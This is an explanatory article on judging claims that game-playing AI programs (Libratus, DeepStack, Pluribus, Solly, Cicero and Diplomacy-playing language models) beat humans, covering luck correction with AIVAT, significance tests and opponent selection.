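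The choice of opponents is a bigger problem for the claim that Libratus was better than the best humans. The specialists it faced were a much tougher test than players who mostly play other forms of poker. But Polk and Li, who had won the most from Claudico, did not play, and Kim, the highest of the four on Polk's 2015 list, lost by too little to rule out luck. The match shows more convincingly that Libratus was better than a strong group of specialists than that it was better than the single best player. After the match, Sandholm said that the best AI's "ability to do strategic reasoning with imperfect information" had surpassed that of the best humans, a much broader claim than one poker match can support.

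### Solly's hundred hands

Researchers stopped much earlier when they tested Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Solly played a reduced version in which each player gets three random digits from 1 to 3. Players bid on how often a digit appears in everyone's hands combined, for example "four twos", and each must raise the bid or challenge it. If all the other players challenge, the bidder may raise once more or accept a count. The bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the bid is correct and otherwise pays each of them one unit.

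In *Outbidding and Outbluffing Elite Humans*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) call Solly "the first AI to defeat elite human players" at the reduced game. They recruited seven people who had played for high stakes on Wall Street in the 1980s and 1990s. Solly played 100 hands in each of three formats.

| Format | Solly's win rate | Units won per hand | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, three digits | 48% | −0.04 | 0.10 |
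| Two players, five digits from 1 to 5 | 55% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Three players, three digits | 54% | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Solly finished ahead in two of the three series and slightly behind in the third. Its best result was against two humans at once, with p of about 0.26 and a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.46. None of the three results is statistically significant, so the evidence does not establish that Solly was better than its opponents.

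Dewey and colleagues also make the milder claim that Solly played "at an elite human level". This claim has the same problem as Claudico's tie, because 100 hands are too few to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction. In the two-player game with three digits, the interval runs from a loss of 0.24 units per hand to a gain of 0.16.

Solly won only 0.09 units per hand against OpenAI's language model o3 in the two-player game, about half its margin in the three-player game with humans. But they played 1,000 hands, so the standard error was 0.03 and the result was clearly significant. The three-player test needed many more hands too. Its standard error of 0.15 after 100 hands implies a standard deviation of 1.5 units per hand, so if Solly's true edge was 0.17 units per hand, about 600 hands would have given it an 80% chance of a significant win.

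## Correcting a poker result for luck

Developers can make a poker result more precise by estimating how lucky each side was and subtracting that luck from the score. This is faster and cheaper than playing more hands. Mirrored deals cancel some of the luck, but a calculation from the record of play can remove much more, because the developers know the probability of every deal and of every choice their program made.

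### Control variates

A control variate is a quantity that moves with luck and whose true average is known. Let v be the result of a hand and w a measure of luck that averages exactly zero. The corrected result is

v − c × w

where c is a constant. Subtracting something that averages zero leaves the long-run average unchanged. But if w tends to be high when v is high, the corrected results are less spread out, so the standard error is smaller.

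The reduction in variance (the square of the standard deviation) depends on r, the correlation between v and w. With the best choice of c, the variance falls to 1 − r² of its original value, according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026). A correlation of 0.9 would leave 19% of the variance, so a match would need only 19% as many hands for the same precision.

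### A worked example with one card

Suppose a program is dealt either an ace or a deuce. With an ace it wins 8 or 4 chips, and with a deuce it loses 2 or 6, depending on the betting. All four results are equally likely, so the program's true average is +1 chip per hand.

Before the match, the developers write down a value estimate for each card, say +5 for an ace and −5 for a deuce. The average of the two estimates is 0. After each deal, they add a correction:

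correction = average estimate − estimate for the card dealt

The correction is −5 chips for an ace and +5 for a deuce. If the program gets seven aces in ten hands, its raw average will be around +3, but its corrected average will still be around +1.

The table shows the corrected results for these estimates and for two worse sets.

| Card | Raw result | Estimates +5 and −5 | Estimates +1 and −1 | Estimates −5 and +5 |
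|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ace | +8 | +3 | +7 | +13 |
| Ace | +4 | −1 | +3 | +9 |
| Deuce | −2 | +3 | −1 | −7 |
| Deuce | −6 | −1 | −5 | −11 |
| Average | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Standard deviation | 5.4 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 10.2 |

The first set of estimates cuts the number of hands needed to about a seventh. The conservative estimates reduce it much less, and the backwards ones, which rate a deuce above an ace, make the results noisier than no correction. The average is +1 whatever the estimates are, because each card comes up half the time and the corrections for the two cards cancel out.

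Correcting for luck with bad estimates can make a result less precise. When Kim and Sandholm corrected 10,000 real poker hands with estimates learned from a small sample, the standard error rose from 88 to 99 mbb per hand.

### What AIVAT corrects

AIVAT, the action-informed value assessment tool, applies this idea to a whole hand of poker. Burch and colleagues built it from three parts.

The first part corrects for chance events. Each time the dealer turns a card, AIVAT adds the average estimate over all the cards that could have come and subtracts the estimate for the card that did, as in the example.

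The second part does the same for the program's own random choices. Suppose the program bluffs a quarter of the time in some position and checks otherwise, and its opponent happens to hold a strong hand. The people scoring the match can see that hand, though the program can't, and they estimate that bluffing is worth −8 chips and checking 0, for an average of −2. If the program bluffs, AIVAT adds 6 chips to its score, and if it checks, AIVAT subtracts 2. Since the program checks three times as often as it bluffs, these corrections also average zero.

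The third part averages over the hands the program could have held. Suppose the program bets 10 chips with a queen, and the human calls with a king and wins 10. Suppose also that the program was equally likely to hold an ace and would have bet the same way with it. The human couldn't see the program's card, so they would have called against the ace too and lost 10. AIVAT therefore scores the hand as 0, the average of the two results. In real poker, it weights each possible hand by how likely the program was to hold it and play it that way.

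AIVAT cannot correct for the human's random choices, because nobody knows the probabilities behind them. The gain from a lucky bluff therefore stays in the human's adjusted result.

Burch and colleagues proved that the corrected average is unbiased for any fixed value estimates. Players who know the scoring method therefore cannot raise their expected score by adapting their play to it.

### How much it saves

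Burch and colleagues measured the saving on a million hands of no-limit hold'em that a weak program played against itself. The big blind was 2 chips. MIVAT is an older method that corrects only for chance events.

| Method | Standard deviation per hand (chips) | Hands needed, relative to counting chips |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 26.0 | 100% |
| MIVAT | 21.3 | 67% |
| MIVAT plus averaging over possible hands | 16.1 | 38% |
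| AIVAT | 8.1 | 10% |

AIVAT did this with crude value estimates from a simplified game that did not distinguish between most sets of cards. Better estimates remove more of the luck. In Leduc hold'em, a tiny form of poker where near-perfect estimates are possible, AIVAT removed 99.8% of the standard deviation when a program played itself. It still removed 75% when the opponent called or raised at random, so that the estimates no longer matched the play. The true average in the second test was known to be 0.694 chips. After 100,000 hands, AIVAT gave 0.691, while counting chips gave 0.717.

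Researchers now use AIVAT to test language models at poker. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports that AIVAT cut the variance about 30-fold, which made 5,000 hands as informative as 150,000 without it. In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) found a median 54-fold reduction across 15 versions of language-model players and 71,439 hands.

### Why the estimates must come first

The proof that AIVAT is unbiased assumes that nobody chose the value estimates after seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm broke this assumption by tuning the estimates to minimize the variance on the 10,000 published hands that the six-player program Pluribus played against professionals. Every player then appeared to be winning more than 2,000 mbb per hand, which is impossible because one player's winnings are the others' losses.

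Kim and Sandholm then tuned the estimates separately for each player and each conclusion. This let them "prove" that any of the 14 players had won and that the same player had lost, with p-values below 10⁻⁶⁰ both times. They know of no published AIVAT result that broke the rule, and they say the original Pluribus result was correct.

Li and colleagues show that developers can keep improving the estimates during a match, as long as the estimates used for each hand come only from earlier hands.

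AIVAT also doesn't correct for stopping a match at a convenient moment. Li and colleagues simulated matches between equal players, repeatedly checking an ordinary 95% interval and stopping as soon as it favoured one side. This produced a false winner 61% of the time. Stopping early requires a confidence sequence, a wider kind of interval that stays valid however often researchers check it.

### DeepStack

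DeepStack was the first program to beat professionals at heads-up no-limit hold'em by a statistically significant margin. Its developers at the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague tested it online between 7 November and 12 December 2016, a month before the Libratus match.

The International Federation of Poker, which also supported the research, helped find players through its national member organisations. Moravčík and colleagues accepted anyone who described themselves as a "professional poker player" when registering. They recruited 33 people from 17 countries and asked each to play 3,000 hands within four weeks, on up to four tables at once. The top three finishers, ranked by AIVAT score, won 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars. Everyone else got nothing, so a player who was doing badly had little reason to continue. Only 11 players completed all 3,000 hands, one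 of them after the deadline.

DeepStack won 492 mbb per hand over 44,852 hands, with a 95% interval of ±220. AIVAT corrected this to 486 ± 40. The two averages are almost the same, so DeepStack had been only slightly lucky overall, but the corrected interval is less than a fifth as wide. An interval that narrow from chip counts alone would have required about 30 times as many hands, or 1.4 million. The value estimates came from DeepStack's own neural networks, which the developers had trained before the match on randomly generated positions, so the estimates were not fitted to the match results.

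AIVAT made a much bigger difference to the individual results. The table gives DeepStack's win rate against each of the 11 finishers in mbb per hand, with 95% intervals.

| Player | Corrected with AIVAT | Counting chips |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Sturc | 70 ± 119 | −515 ± 575 |
| Stanislav Voloshin | 126 ± 103 | −65 ± 648 |
| Prakshat Shrimankar | 139 ± 97 | 174 ± 667 |
| Ivan Shabalin | 170 ± 99 | 153 ± 633 |
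| Lucas Schaumann | 207 ± 87 | 160 ± 576 |
| Phil Laak | 212 ± 143 | 774 ± 677 |
| Kaishi Sun | 363 ± 116 | 5 ± 729 |
| Dmitry Lesnoy | 411 ± 138 | −87 ± 753 |
| Antonio Parlavecchio | 618 ± 212 | 1,096 ± 962 |
| Pol Dmit | 1,008 ± 156 | 883 ± 793 |
| Muskan Sethi | 1,009 ± 184 | 2,144 ± 1,019 |

Sturc, Voloshin and Lesnoy all finished with more chips than they started with, and by chip count DeepStack had a statistically significant lead over only four of the 11 players. After the correction for luck, DeepStack was ahead of all 11, and its lead was statistically significant against everyone except Sturc.

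### Whether DeepStack's opponents were good enough

Libratus's developers, Brown and Sandholm, objected that the professionals DeepStack had beaten were "not specialists in HUNL" (heads-up no-limit hold'em). They added that nobody had shown DeepStack beating the best earlier programs, whereas Libratus had beaten the strongest of them, Baby Tartanian8, by 63 mbb per hand. Brown and Sandholm had a competing program to promote, but DeepStack's own figures support their objections.

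Going by the published totals, the 22 players who dropped out lost about 740 mbb per hand on average, only slightly less than the 750 they would have lost by folding every hand. Sethi and Dmit would have lost less by always folding. Specialists playing seriously would not lose at that rate; Libratus won 147 mbb per hand from the four it faced.

DeepStack's developers do not seem to have answered the objection directly. In their paper, they call Libratus's opponents "professional heads-up poker specialists" but never describe DeepStack's opponents that way. They could point out that DeepStack also beat the stronger players in its pool. The six finishers who did best lost 154 mbb per hand on average, close to Libratus's margin, although selecting them by their results makes them look better than they were. AIVAT cannot settle the objection, because it makes a result more precise but does not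 change how strong the opponents were.

There is little later evidence of how DeepStack compares with other programs. *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2020) describes a rebuilt version of DeepStack that lost to Slumbot, a leading program of the time, by 63 mbb per hand with a standard error of 40. The loss is not statistically significant (two-sided p of about 0.12), and the original might have played better than the copy. DeepStack's results justify the claim that it beat professional poker players, but not the claim that it was better than the best heads-up players.

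### Pluribus against five professionals

Pluribus plays six-player no-limit hold'em, with each player starting every hand with 100 big blinds. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) tested it against a pool of 13 professionals who had each won at least $1 million at the game. The pool included all four of Libratus's opponents. Five volunteers at a time played against one copy of Pluribus, for 10,000 hands over 12 days.

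Each human kept the same alias throughout, so the others could learn that player's habits without knowing who it was. Everyone knew which player was Pluribus, and Pluribus did not adapt to anyone.

The players shared $50,000. Each earned

$1 + $0.005 × X

per hand, where X was their win rate in mbb per hand after a correction for luck, limited to between −120 and 120. Pay therefore ranged from $0.40 to $1.60 a hand. Unlike DeepStack's prizes, this gave every player a reason to play every hand well. The players did not learn their corrected win rates until the experiment was over, so nobody had a reason to gamble in order to catch up.

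After correction with AIVAT, Pluribus's win rate was 48 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 25. Brown and Sandholm report a one-tailed p-value of 0.028. The two-tailed value is about 0.055, and the 95% interval runs from −1 to 97. A one-tailed test is reasonable if the researchers chose it in advance and cared only about whether Pluribus was winning. The evidence that Claudico lost in 2015 was about as strong, with a two-tailed p-value of about 0.057, but Carnegie Mellon called that result a "statistical tie".

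The professionals accidentally played 13 extra hands. Brown and Sandholm excluded them, although including them would have raised the win rate from 47.7 to 50.9. If the standard error had stayed about the same, the two-sided p-value would have dropped to about 0.04. Because 13 hands in 10,000 could move the result across the 5% threshold, it should matter little which side the result falls on.

### A loss in chips

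Pluribus lost chips in this experiment. Kim and Sandholm report an uncorrected result of −70 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 88. The claim that it won depends entirely on the AIVAT correction.

The uncorrected result is consistent with a true win rate of 48, since its interval runs from −242 to 102. The chip count after 10,000 hands is very weak evidence of who was better, because a program with that win rate would still finish behind in roughly three out of ten such experiments.

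However, outsiders cannot repeat the correction. Brown and Sandholm released the record of every hand but kept the code private because people could misuse it in poker games played for money. Without the probabilities behind Pluribus's choices, outside analysts can correct only for luck in the cards. Kim and Sandholm's most precise estimate using this method was −22 with a standard error of 75, which is compatible with either a win or a loss. Because Sandholm helped build Pluribus, their assurance that the original result was correct is informed but not independent.

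### Beating the group and beating each member

Brown and Sandholm write that the win rate "implies that Pluribus is stronger than the human opponents". They tested whether Pluribus made a profit against the group, which is a weaker claim. Pluribus's 48 mbb per hand came from five people, who lost just under 10 each on average. One of them could have won 60 while the other four lost heavily, so Pluribus could have made its profit without being the best player at the table.

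AIVAT could not rule this out, because it could not usefully correct the humans' scores. The humans gave no probabilities for their actions, and Pluribus played little part in most of the hands they contested. Brown and Sandholm instead made a simpler correction for the private cards each player was dealt, and published each participant's results, identifying participants only by letter.

Participant A, who played 9,121 of the 10,000 hands, won an estimated 142 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 86. Five of the 13 participants had higher estimated win rates than Pluribus, and seven had negative rates. None of the estimates differs significantly from zero, and Brown and Sandholm warn against using them to draw conclusions about individuals. The experiment does not show whether Pluribus was better than its strongest opponent.

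### Five copies against one human

A second experiment compared Pluribus more directly with individual players. Chris Ferguson, who won the main event of the 2000 World Series of Poker, and Darren Elias, who holds four World Poker Tour titles, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. They played at home on their own schedule. Each received $2,000, and whoever did better received another $2,000. The copies had no information about which player was human, so they could not deliberately work together against him.

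With five of the six strategies known, AIVAT could remove much more of the luck from the human's score. Brown and Sandholm also replayed each hand with a sixth copy of Pluribus in the human's seat and subtracted its result from the human's. Because that copy breaks even on average against five identical copies, its result serves as another control variate.

The table gives Pluribus's results in both experiments, in mbb per hand.

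| Opponents | Hands | Win rate | Standard error | One-sided p | Two-sided p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals at a time | 10,000 | 47.7 | 25.0 | 0.028 | 0.056 | −1 to 97 |
| Elias and Ferguson combined | 10,000 | 32.7 | 14.9 | 0.014 | 0.028 | 3 to 62 |
| Darren Elias | 5,000 | 40.2 | 21.9 | 0.033 | 0.066 | −3 to 83 |
| Chris Ferguson | 5,000 | 25.2 | 20.2 | 0.106 | 0.21 | −14 to 65 |

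The combined result is significant on either test, which is good evidence that the two men, taken together, did worse than Pluribus would have in the same seat. But Pluribus played all five other seats, and a result against five identical programs may not carry over to a table of people, where each person's play also affects how much the others win.

The results for each player separately are weaker. Elias's is significant on a one-sided test but not a two-sided one, and Ferguson's is not significant on either. Brown and Sandholm suggest that Ferguson may have lost less because he folded more often in difficult, unfamiliar situations. However, the two win rates differ by only 15 mbb per hand, with a standard error of about 30, so the difference may be due to chance.

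## Testing in games with several players

Pluribus could make a profit against a group of poker professionals without being the best player at the table. Poker gives its players few chances to help each other, but in Diplomacy, a board game for seven, a player needs help from at least one rival to do well. A program's results in Diplomacy therefore depend on who the other six players are and whom they decide to work with.

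### Why the other players matter

With three or more players, even an equilibrium strategy can lose on average. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla each secretly name one of the other two. If two of them name each other, they win half a point each and the third loses a point. Otherwise nobody scores. If all three choose at random, they are playing a Nash equilibrium and each averages zero. But if Ben and Carla agree to always name each other, Ann loses a point in every game whatever she does, so her terrible record would be due only to their agreement.

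Cooperation also causes problems for programs that learn by playing copies of themselves. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that such a program can settle on ways of cooperating that people do not use. An earlier program, DORA, which the paper describes as superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy, scored slightly below average against people in the seven-player game. The paper adds that two equally well-trained programs can each look very weak when playing among copies of the other.

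### The rules and the scoring

The Diplomacy map shows Europe just before the First World War, divided into 75 regions. Seven players each control one country: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who holds 18 of them wins outright. Each player starts with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each.

Each turn in Diplomacy, the players secretly write an order for each of their units and reveal all the orders at once. A unit can stay put, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, and a fleet can carry an army across water. If two units compete for a region, the one with more support gets it. If their support is equal, usually neither moves. Units can support other players' units, so an ally can break a deadlock, although only one player can win the game.

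In the full game of Diplomacy, players negotiate in private before each turn, and their promises are not binding. In the "no-press" version, players cannot send messages, so they signal through their moves, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit.

Most games end without an outright winner, and the players then divide the points. Under draw-size scoring, all surviving players get equal shares. Under sum-of-squares scoring, a player with Cᵢ supply centres gets

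score = Cᵢ² / (C₁² + C₂² + … + C₇²)

Suppose five players survive, with 10, 8, 7, 5 and 4 centres. The squares add up to 254, so the leader gets 100/254, or 39%, and the smallest survivor gets 16/254, or 6%. Under draw-size scoring, each of the five would get 20%.

Under both scoring systems, the seven players' scores add up to 100%, so the average is 1/7, or 14.3%. A program can therefore score well above average without winning most of its games. The starting positions also differ in strength. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reports that people playing no-press games on the website webDiplomacy average 18.2% as Turkey but 11.0% as Austria. A fair test has to spread a program's games over all seven countries or correct for the difference.

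The same paper shows that the choice of opponents can change which of two programs looks stronger. Gray and colleagues built a program that imitates people, a second that plays a best response to the imitator, and a third called SearchBot. Against six copies of the imitator, the best-response program scored 69% and SearchBot scored 53%. But the best-response program scored only 11% against six SearchBots, while SearchBot scored 17% against six copies of the best-response program.

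Meta (called Facebook until 2021) tested three of its Diplomacy programs against people. The standard error for Cicero is an estimate.

| | SearchBot (2020) | Diplodocus-High (2022) | Cicero (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | No-press | No-press | Full game with messages |
| Games against people | 116 | 50 | 40 |
| Average score | 26.6% | 27% | 25.8% |
| Standard error | 3.2 points | 4 points | About 4.5 points |
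| Rank | 17th of 901 | 1st of 43 | 2nd of 19 |
| Players in the ranking | No-press players on webDiplomacy | Participants with at least 5 games | League players with at least 5 games alongside Cicero |
| Time per turn | Mostly 24 hours | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

### SearchBot on webDiplomacy

The Diplomacy program SearchBot played anonymously on webDiplomacy for three months, winning 16 games, drawing 43 and losing 57. That would be a losing record in chess, but Diplomacy has seven players, so the average score is one-seventh, or 14.3%. SearchBot's average was almost four standard errors above that, so it was clearly better than its average opponent. Sixteen people on the site had higher ratings, however, so it was not better than the best players.

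The figures combine results from different versions of the program and different scoring systems. Games on the site often take one or two months, and Gray and colleagues did not want to pause development for that long, so they fixed bugs and updated the program during the test. SearchBot also played under several accounts, which they merged for the rating. The host of each game chose the scoring system, usually draw-size scoring. If every game had used sum-of-squares scoring, which SearchBot was designed for, its average would have been 30.9%, which differs from the reported average by more than one standard error.

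Gray and colleagues also invited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, the top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, to look for weaknesses in SearchBot. In each of 35 games, one of them played against six copies of SearchBot. Their average score was 5.7%, and all their points came from the five games they played as France. Against six copies of the imitator, they averaged 22.5%.

Gray and colleagues conclude from the experts' low scores that expert humans cannot exploit SearchBot. But each expert played against six opponents that all reasoned in the same way, with no other person to ally with. The scores do not show how one SearchBot would do in a game with six experts.

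### The Diplodocus tournament

Meta tested Diplodocus in its own tournament of 200 games with 62 people, recruited through webDiplomacy and Diplomacy mailing lists. Each game had six people and one program. Two versions of Diplodocus, High and Low, played 50 games each, as did two other programs, DORA and BRBot. BRBot was trained to beat an imitation of human play.

These are the top six in the tournament's Elo ranking, plus DORA. The ratings also take account of the country each player was given.

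| Rank | Player | Elo | Average score | Standard error | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diplodocus-High | 181 | 27% | 4 points | 50 |
| 2 | Human | 162 | 25% | 6 points | 13 |
| 3 | Diplodocus-Low | 152 | 26% | 4 points | 50 |
| 4 | Human | 138 | 22% | 9 points | 7 |
| 5 | Human | 136 | 22% | 3 points | 57 |
| 6 | BRBot | 119 | 23% | 4 points | 50 |
| 32 | DORA | −20 | 13% | 3 points | 50 |

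Diplodocus-High finished first, but its lead over the second-placed player was 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7 points. Its 5-point lead over the person who played 57 games was only about one standard error. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the results "do not conclusively demonstrate" that Diplodocus outperforms the best human players. They claim only that it plays at least as well as the experts in this group.

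According to the abstract of their paper, both versions had a higher average score than anyone else who played more than two games. Two people averaged more, one with 35% over two games and the other with 29% in a single game. Leaving them out is reasonable, because one or two games are very weak evidence of a player's strength.

Meta paid participants by the hour so that nobody could earn more by secretly teaming up with another player, but this meant that, unlike the Stratego champion Pim Niemeijer, they earned nothing extra for playing well. Each tournament game was supposed to end at a random point, but the contractor mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so too early. This probably did not help the programs, because they had trained for the intended endings.

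Three expert players then reviewed some of the games without knowing which program was which. All three picked one of the two Diplodocus versions as the strongest program, but they disagreed about which. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another called it "very weak". Each expert saw different games, seven per program, which may explain part of the disagreement.

The reviews also show how grudges affect results. One expert thought DORA failed to allow for people's vindictiveness. When DORA played Turkey in one game, it repeatedly seemed to expect that Russia would not attack. A program that assumes everyone will make the objectively best move can misjudge a player who wants revenge.

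### Cicero's forty games

Cicero plays the full game of Diplomacy, using a language model to negotiate and a separate planning system to choose its moves. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues entered it in an online league on webDiplomacy between 19 August and 13 October 2022, and described the test in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Science, 2022). It played 40 games with 82 different people and sent 5,277 messages.

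According to the paper's abstract, Cicero scored "more than double the average score of the human players", 25.8% against 12.4%. The second number follows from the first, because Cicero's six opponents in each game shared the remaining 74.2% of the points, an average of 12.4% each. Any program that scores above 25% will have more than double its opponents' average. A player who ended every game in an even four-way draw would score exactly 25%.

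If Cicero's results varied as much from game to game as Diplodocus's, the standard error of its score is about 4.5 points and the 95% interval runs from 17% to 35%. Cicero was therefore very probably better than the league's average player, but comparing it with the average does not show how it did against the best players.

The abstract also says Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) lists every participant's average score and number of games, so readers can redo the ranking with a different minimum number of games.

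| Minimum games | Players, including Cicero | Cicero's rank | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 10th | 12% |
| 2 | 46 | 4th | 9% |
| 3 | 34 | 3rd | 9% |
| 5 | 19 | 2nd | 11% |

The cut-off hardly changes the percentage, so setting it at two games did not make Cicero look much better. But "top 10%" leaves out that the group had only 46 members and that three of them did better than Cicero. One of the three averaged 35% over 11 games. That person may have been lucky, since the standard error of an 11-game average is about 8 points, but the best estimate is that they were stronger than Cicero.

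The ranking also includes only games that Cicero played in, so every human player faced Cicero, which never faced itself. An average human player would therefore have scored 12.4% instead of 14.3%, which makes the ranking slightly too favourable to Cicero.

Cicero also came first in an eight-game tournament within the league. The 21 participants could play up to six games each, and only their best three counted. This rule favours people who play more games, because they can drop their bad results. Only six participants played five games or more.

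The Cicero paper claims "human-level performance", which fits these results. Later descriptions claim more. For example, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites one of the two 2022 papers among examples of superhuman performance "as measured against top professionals". Neither 2022 paper claims that its program is better than the best human players.

### What the players knew

The people in the Diplodocus tournament knew that every game included a program, but not which player it was. Cicero played on webDiplomacy, which tells its users that it takes part in AI research and that some types of game include programs. Bakhtin and colleagues did not tell Cicero's opponents that they were playing a program until after the experiment, when they also asked for permission to publish people's conversations.

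Brown and colleagues give a good reason for the secrecy. In an earlier no-press experiment, several participants said they had tried to identify the program so they could attack it. Six people who gang up on one player will usually defeat it, however well it plays. Secrecy prevents this, but the result then applies only to games in which nobody knows about the program.

No player wrote during a game with Cicero that they thought they were playing with a program. In a chat after a game, one player suspected that one of Cicero's accounts was a program, but the suspicion did not spread. Players could not see each other's usernames during games, so it was hard to learn about an opponent over several games.

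The short turns probably helped Cicero pass as human. It sometimes contradicted itself or got the position wrong, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that people overlooked these mistakes because they were in a hurry and make similar ones themselves. They expect slower games, with longer and more detailed negotiations, to be harder for a program.

Short turns also gave Cicero an advantage in the negotiations. A person with five minutes has to negotiate with six other players one at a time. Cicero used a separate machine for its conversation with each player, plus another to update its moves, and needed 10 to 30 seconds to write a message. Part of its success may therefore come from negotiating with everybody at once.

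### Strategy or persuasion

The league games could not show whether Cicero won points because it negotiated well or because it chose good moves. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and with copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. People held 69 of the 168 seats. Turns lasted ten minutes, and players earned at least $70 for a game of about three hours.

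Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, which Wongkamjan and colleagues say "strongly suggests that Cicero has super-human strategy". But Cicero had 59% of the seats, so if everyone had been equally strong, it would have won about 14 games on average and had about a 1% chance of winning 20 or more. The result is good evidence that Cicero was better than these players, whom the researchers recruited from Diplomacy forums, but not that it was better than the best human players. Copies of the same program may also cooperate more easily with each other than with people.

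On average, Cicero finished with more supply centres than people did when playing as each of the seven countries. The gap was large for Austria (7.9 against 1.0) and small for Italy (4.1 against 3.9). Some of these averages come from very few games, as people played as England only five times.

To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned moves before negotiating, and took Cicero's plans from its internal records. They counted a suggestion as successful if the other player made the suggested move without having planned it. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero in 10.9%. Cicero also broke promises less often. Software that compared messages with moves flagged broken promises in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Only about half of the flagged cases were real, so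 these rates are rough.

This time the players knew they would face a program, and they had to guess which opponents were Cicero. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people can reliably identify Cicero, because the guesses reached an average F-score of 0.81 by the end of the game. An F-score combines the share of opponents guessed to be Cicero who really were with the share of Cicero opponents who were identified, and a perfect score is 1. However, about two-thirds of each person's opponents were Cicero. On the usual definition, someone who guessed that every opponent was Cicero would also have scored about 0.8, so the average score alone does not show that people could tell Cicero from a human.

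Players treated Cicero differently from other people. They marked 5.3% of their messages to Cicero as lies, but only 2.0% of those to other people. They also thought Cicero lied to them about twice as often as people did, although it broke fewer promises than people did. This supports the Cicero team's argument that telling players about a program would change how they behave towards it.

The main evidence that strategy explains the wins comes from 180 further games between seven copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. Depending on the game, the three sent normal messages, messages only about moves, or random messages from old games. The best kind of message added 0.2 more supply centres than random messages did (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres.

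These games show that messages make little difference between copies of Cicero, but people may respond differently. In the original developers' simulations, Cicero scored 32.0% against six programs that imitate people, and 13.7% when it could not send messages. The content of the messages hardly mattered, since removing the filters that block nonsense did not lower the score. Sending about four times as many messages raised it to 50.4%. Brown and colleagues explain that the imitators had learned to associate many friendly messages with friendly behaviour, which made them easy to exploit. Against six copies of Cicero, the extra messages made almost no difference.

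Whether talking helps therefore depends on the listener, and neither set of simulations included people. A direct test would have some people play against the normal Cicero and others against a version with restricted messages, then compare the two versions' scores. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned five to ten games against people with a Cicero that could communicate little more than its intended moves. That number of games would be enough to detect only a very large difference. Cicero's weak persuasion and strong results make strategy the more likely explanation for its success, but they do not prove it.

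### Language models since 2025

Newer research mostly uses general-purpose language models, which can play Diplomacy without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) evaluates 16 of them in the full game. Selected models played France in 20 games each, always against the same set of opponents. This makes the models easy to compare with each other, but tests them only in the easiest country to play. The score adds up points for how long a model survives, how many centres it holds and how early it wins. The seven players' scores do not add up to a fixed total, so a model's score cannot be compared with an average share of 14.3%.

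*Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) compares its own system, COS-PLAY, with GPT-5.4, each playing Austria in Diplomacy. Both reached 7 supply centres in their best games, but GPT-5.4 typically ended with 4. In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 play a variant set in ancient China. Because the same model plays every seat, the average score doesn't measure the model's strength.

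*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compares the negotiating tactics of language models with those of people, using only records of games the people played against each other. It finds that further training can make the models negotiate more like people. However, how closely a model copies human tactics doesn't establish whether it can beat good players. To find out, researchers would have to have it play enough games with strong human players, as Meta did with Diplodocus.

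## Calculating how much a perfect opponent could win

In a two-player game, developers can sometimes calculate the most any opponent could win from their program without arranging a match. They need to know how likely the program is to choose each action in every situation. From this they calculate the best response, which is the strategy that wins the most against the program, and how much it wins. The result is exact in small games. In large games, researchers use opponents that are good at attacking the program but not perfect, so the results show only that a perfect opponent could win at least that much.

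### A best response with three cards

*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) illustrates a game tree with Kuhn poker, a toy game played with a jack, a queen and a king. In a simplified version, the program and its opponent each put in one chip and get one card. The program can check, in which case the higher card wins, or bet one more chip, in which case the opponent must call or fold.

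Suppose the program always bets with the king, always checks with the queen and bluffs with half its jacks. The opponent knows these probabilities but not the program's card. The best response to a bet depends on the opponent's own card:

- **King:** The program must be bluffing with a jack, so the opponent calls and wins 2 chips.
- **Jack:** The program must have the king, so the opponent folds and loses 1 chip instead of 2.
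- **Queen:** The program started with the king or the jack, each with probability 1/2. It bets every king and half its jacks, so the two cases have weights of 1/2 and 1/4. Calling earns 1/2 × (−2) + 1/4 × 2 = −0.5 chips, and folding earns 3/4 × (−1) = −0.75. The opponent should call.

An opponent who could see the program's card would fold the queen against the king and call with it against the jack. A best response can't do that, because it has to play the same way in situations the player can't tell apart.

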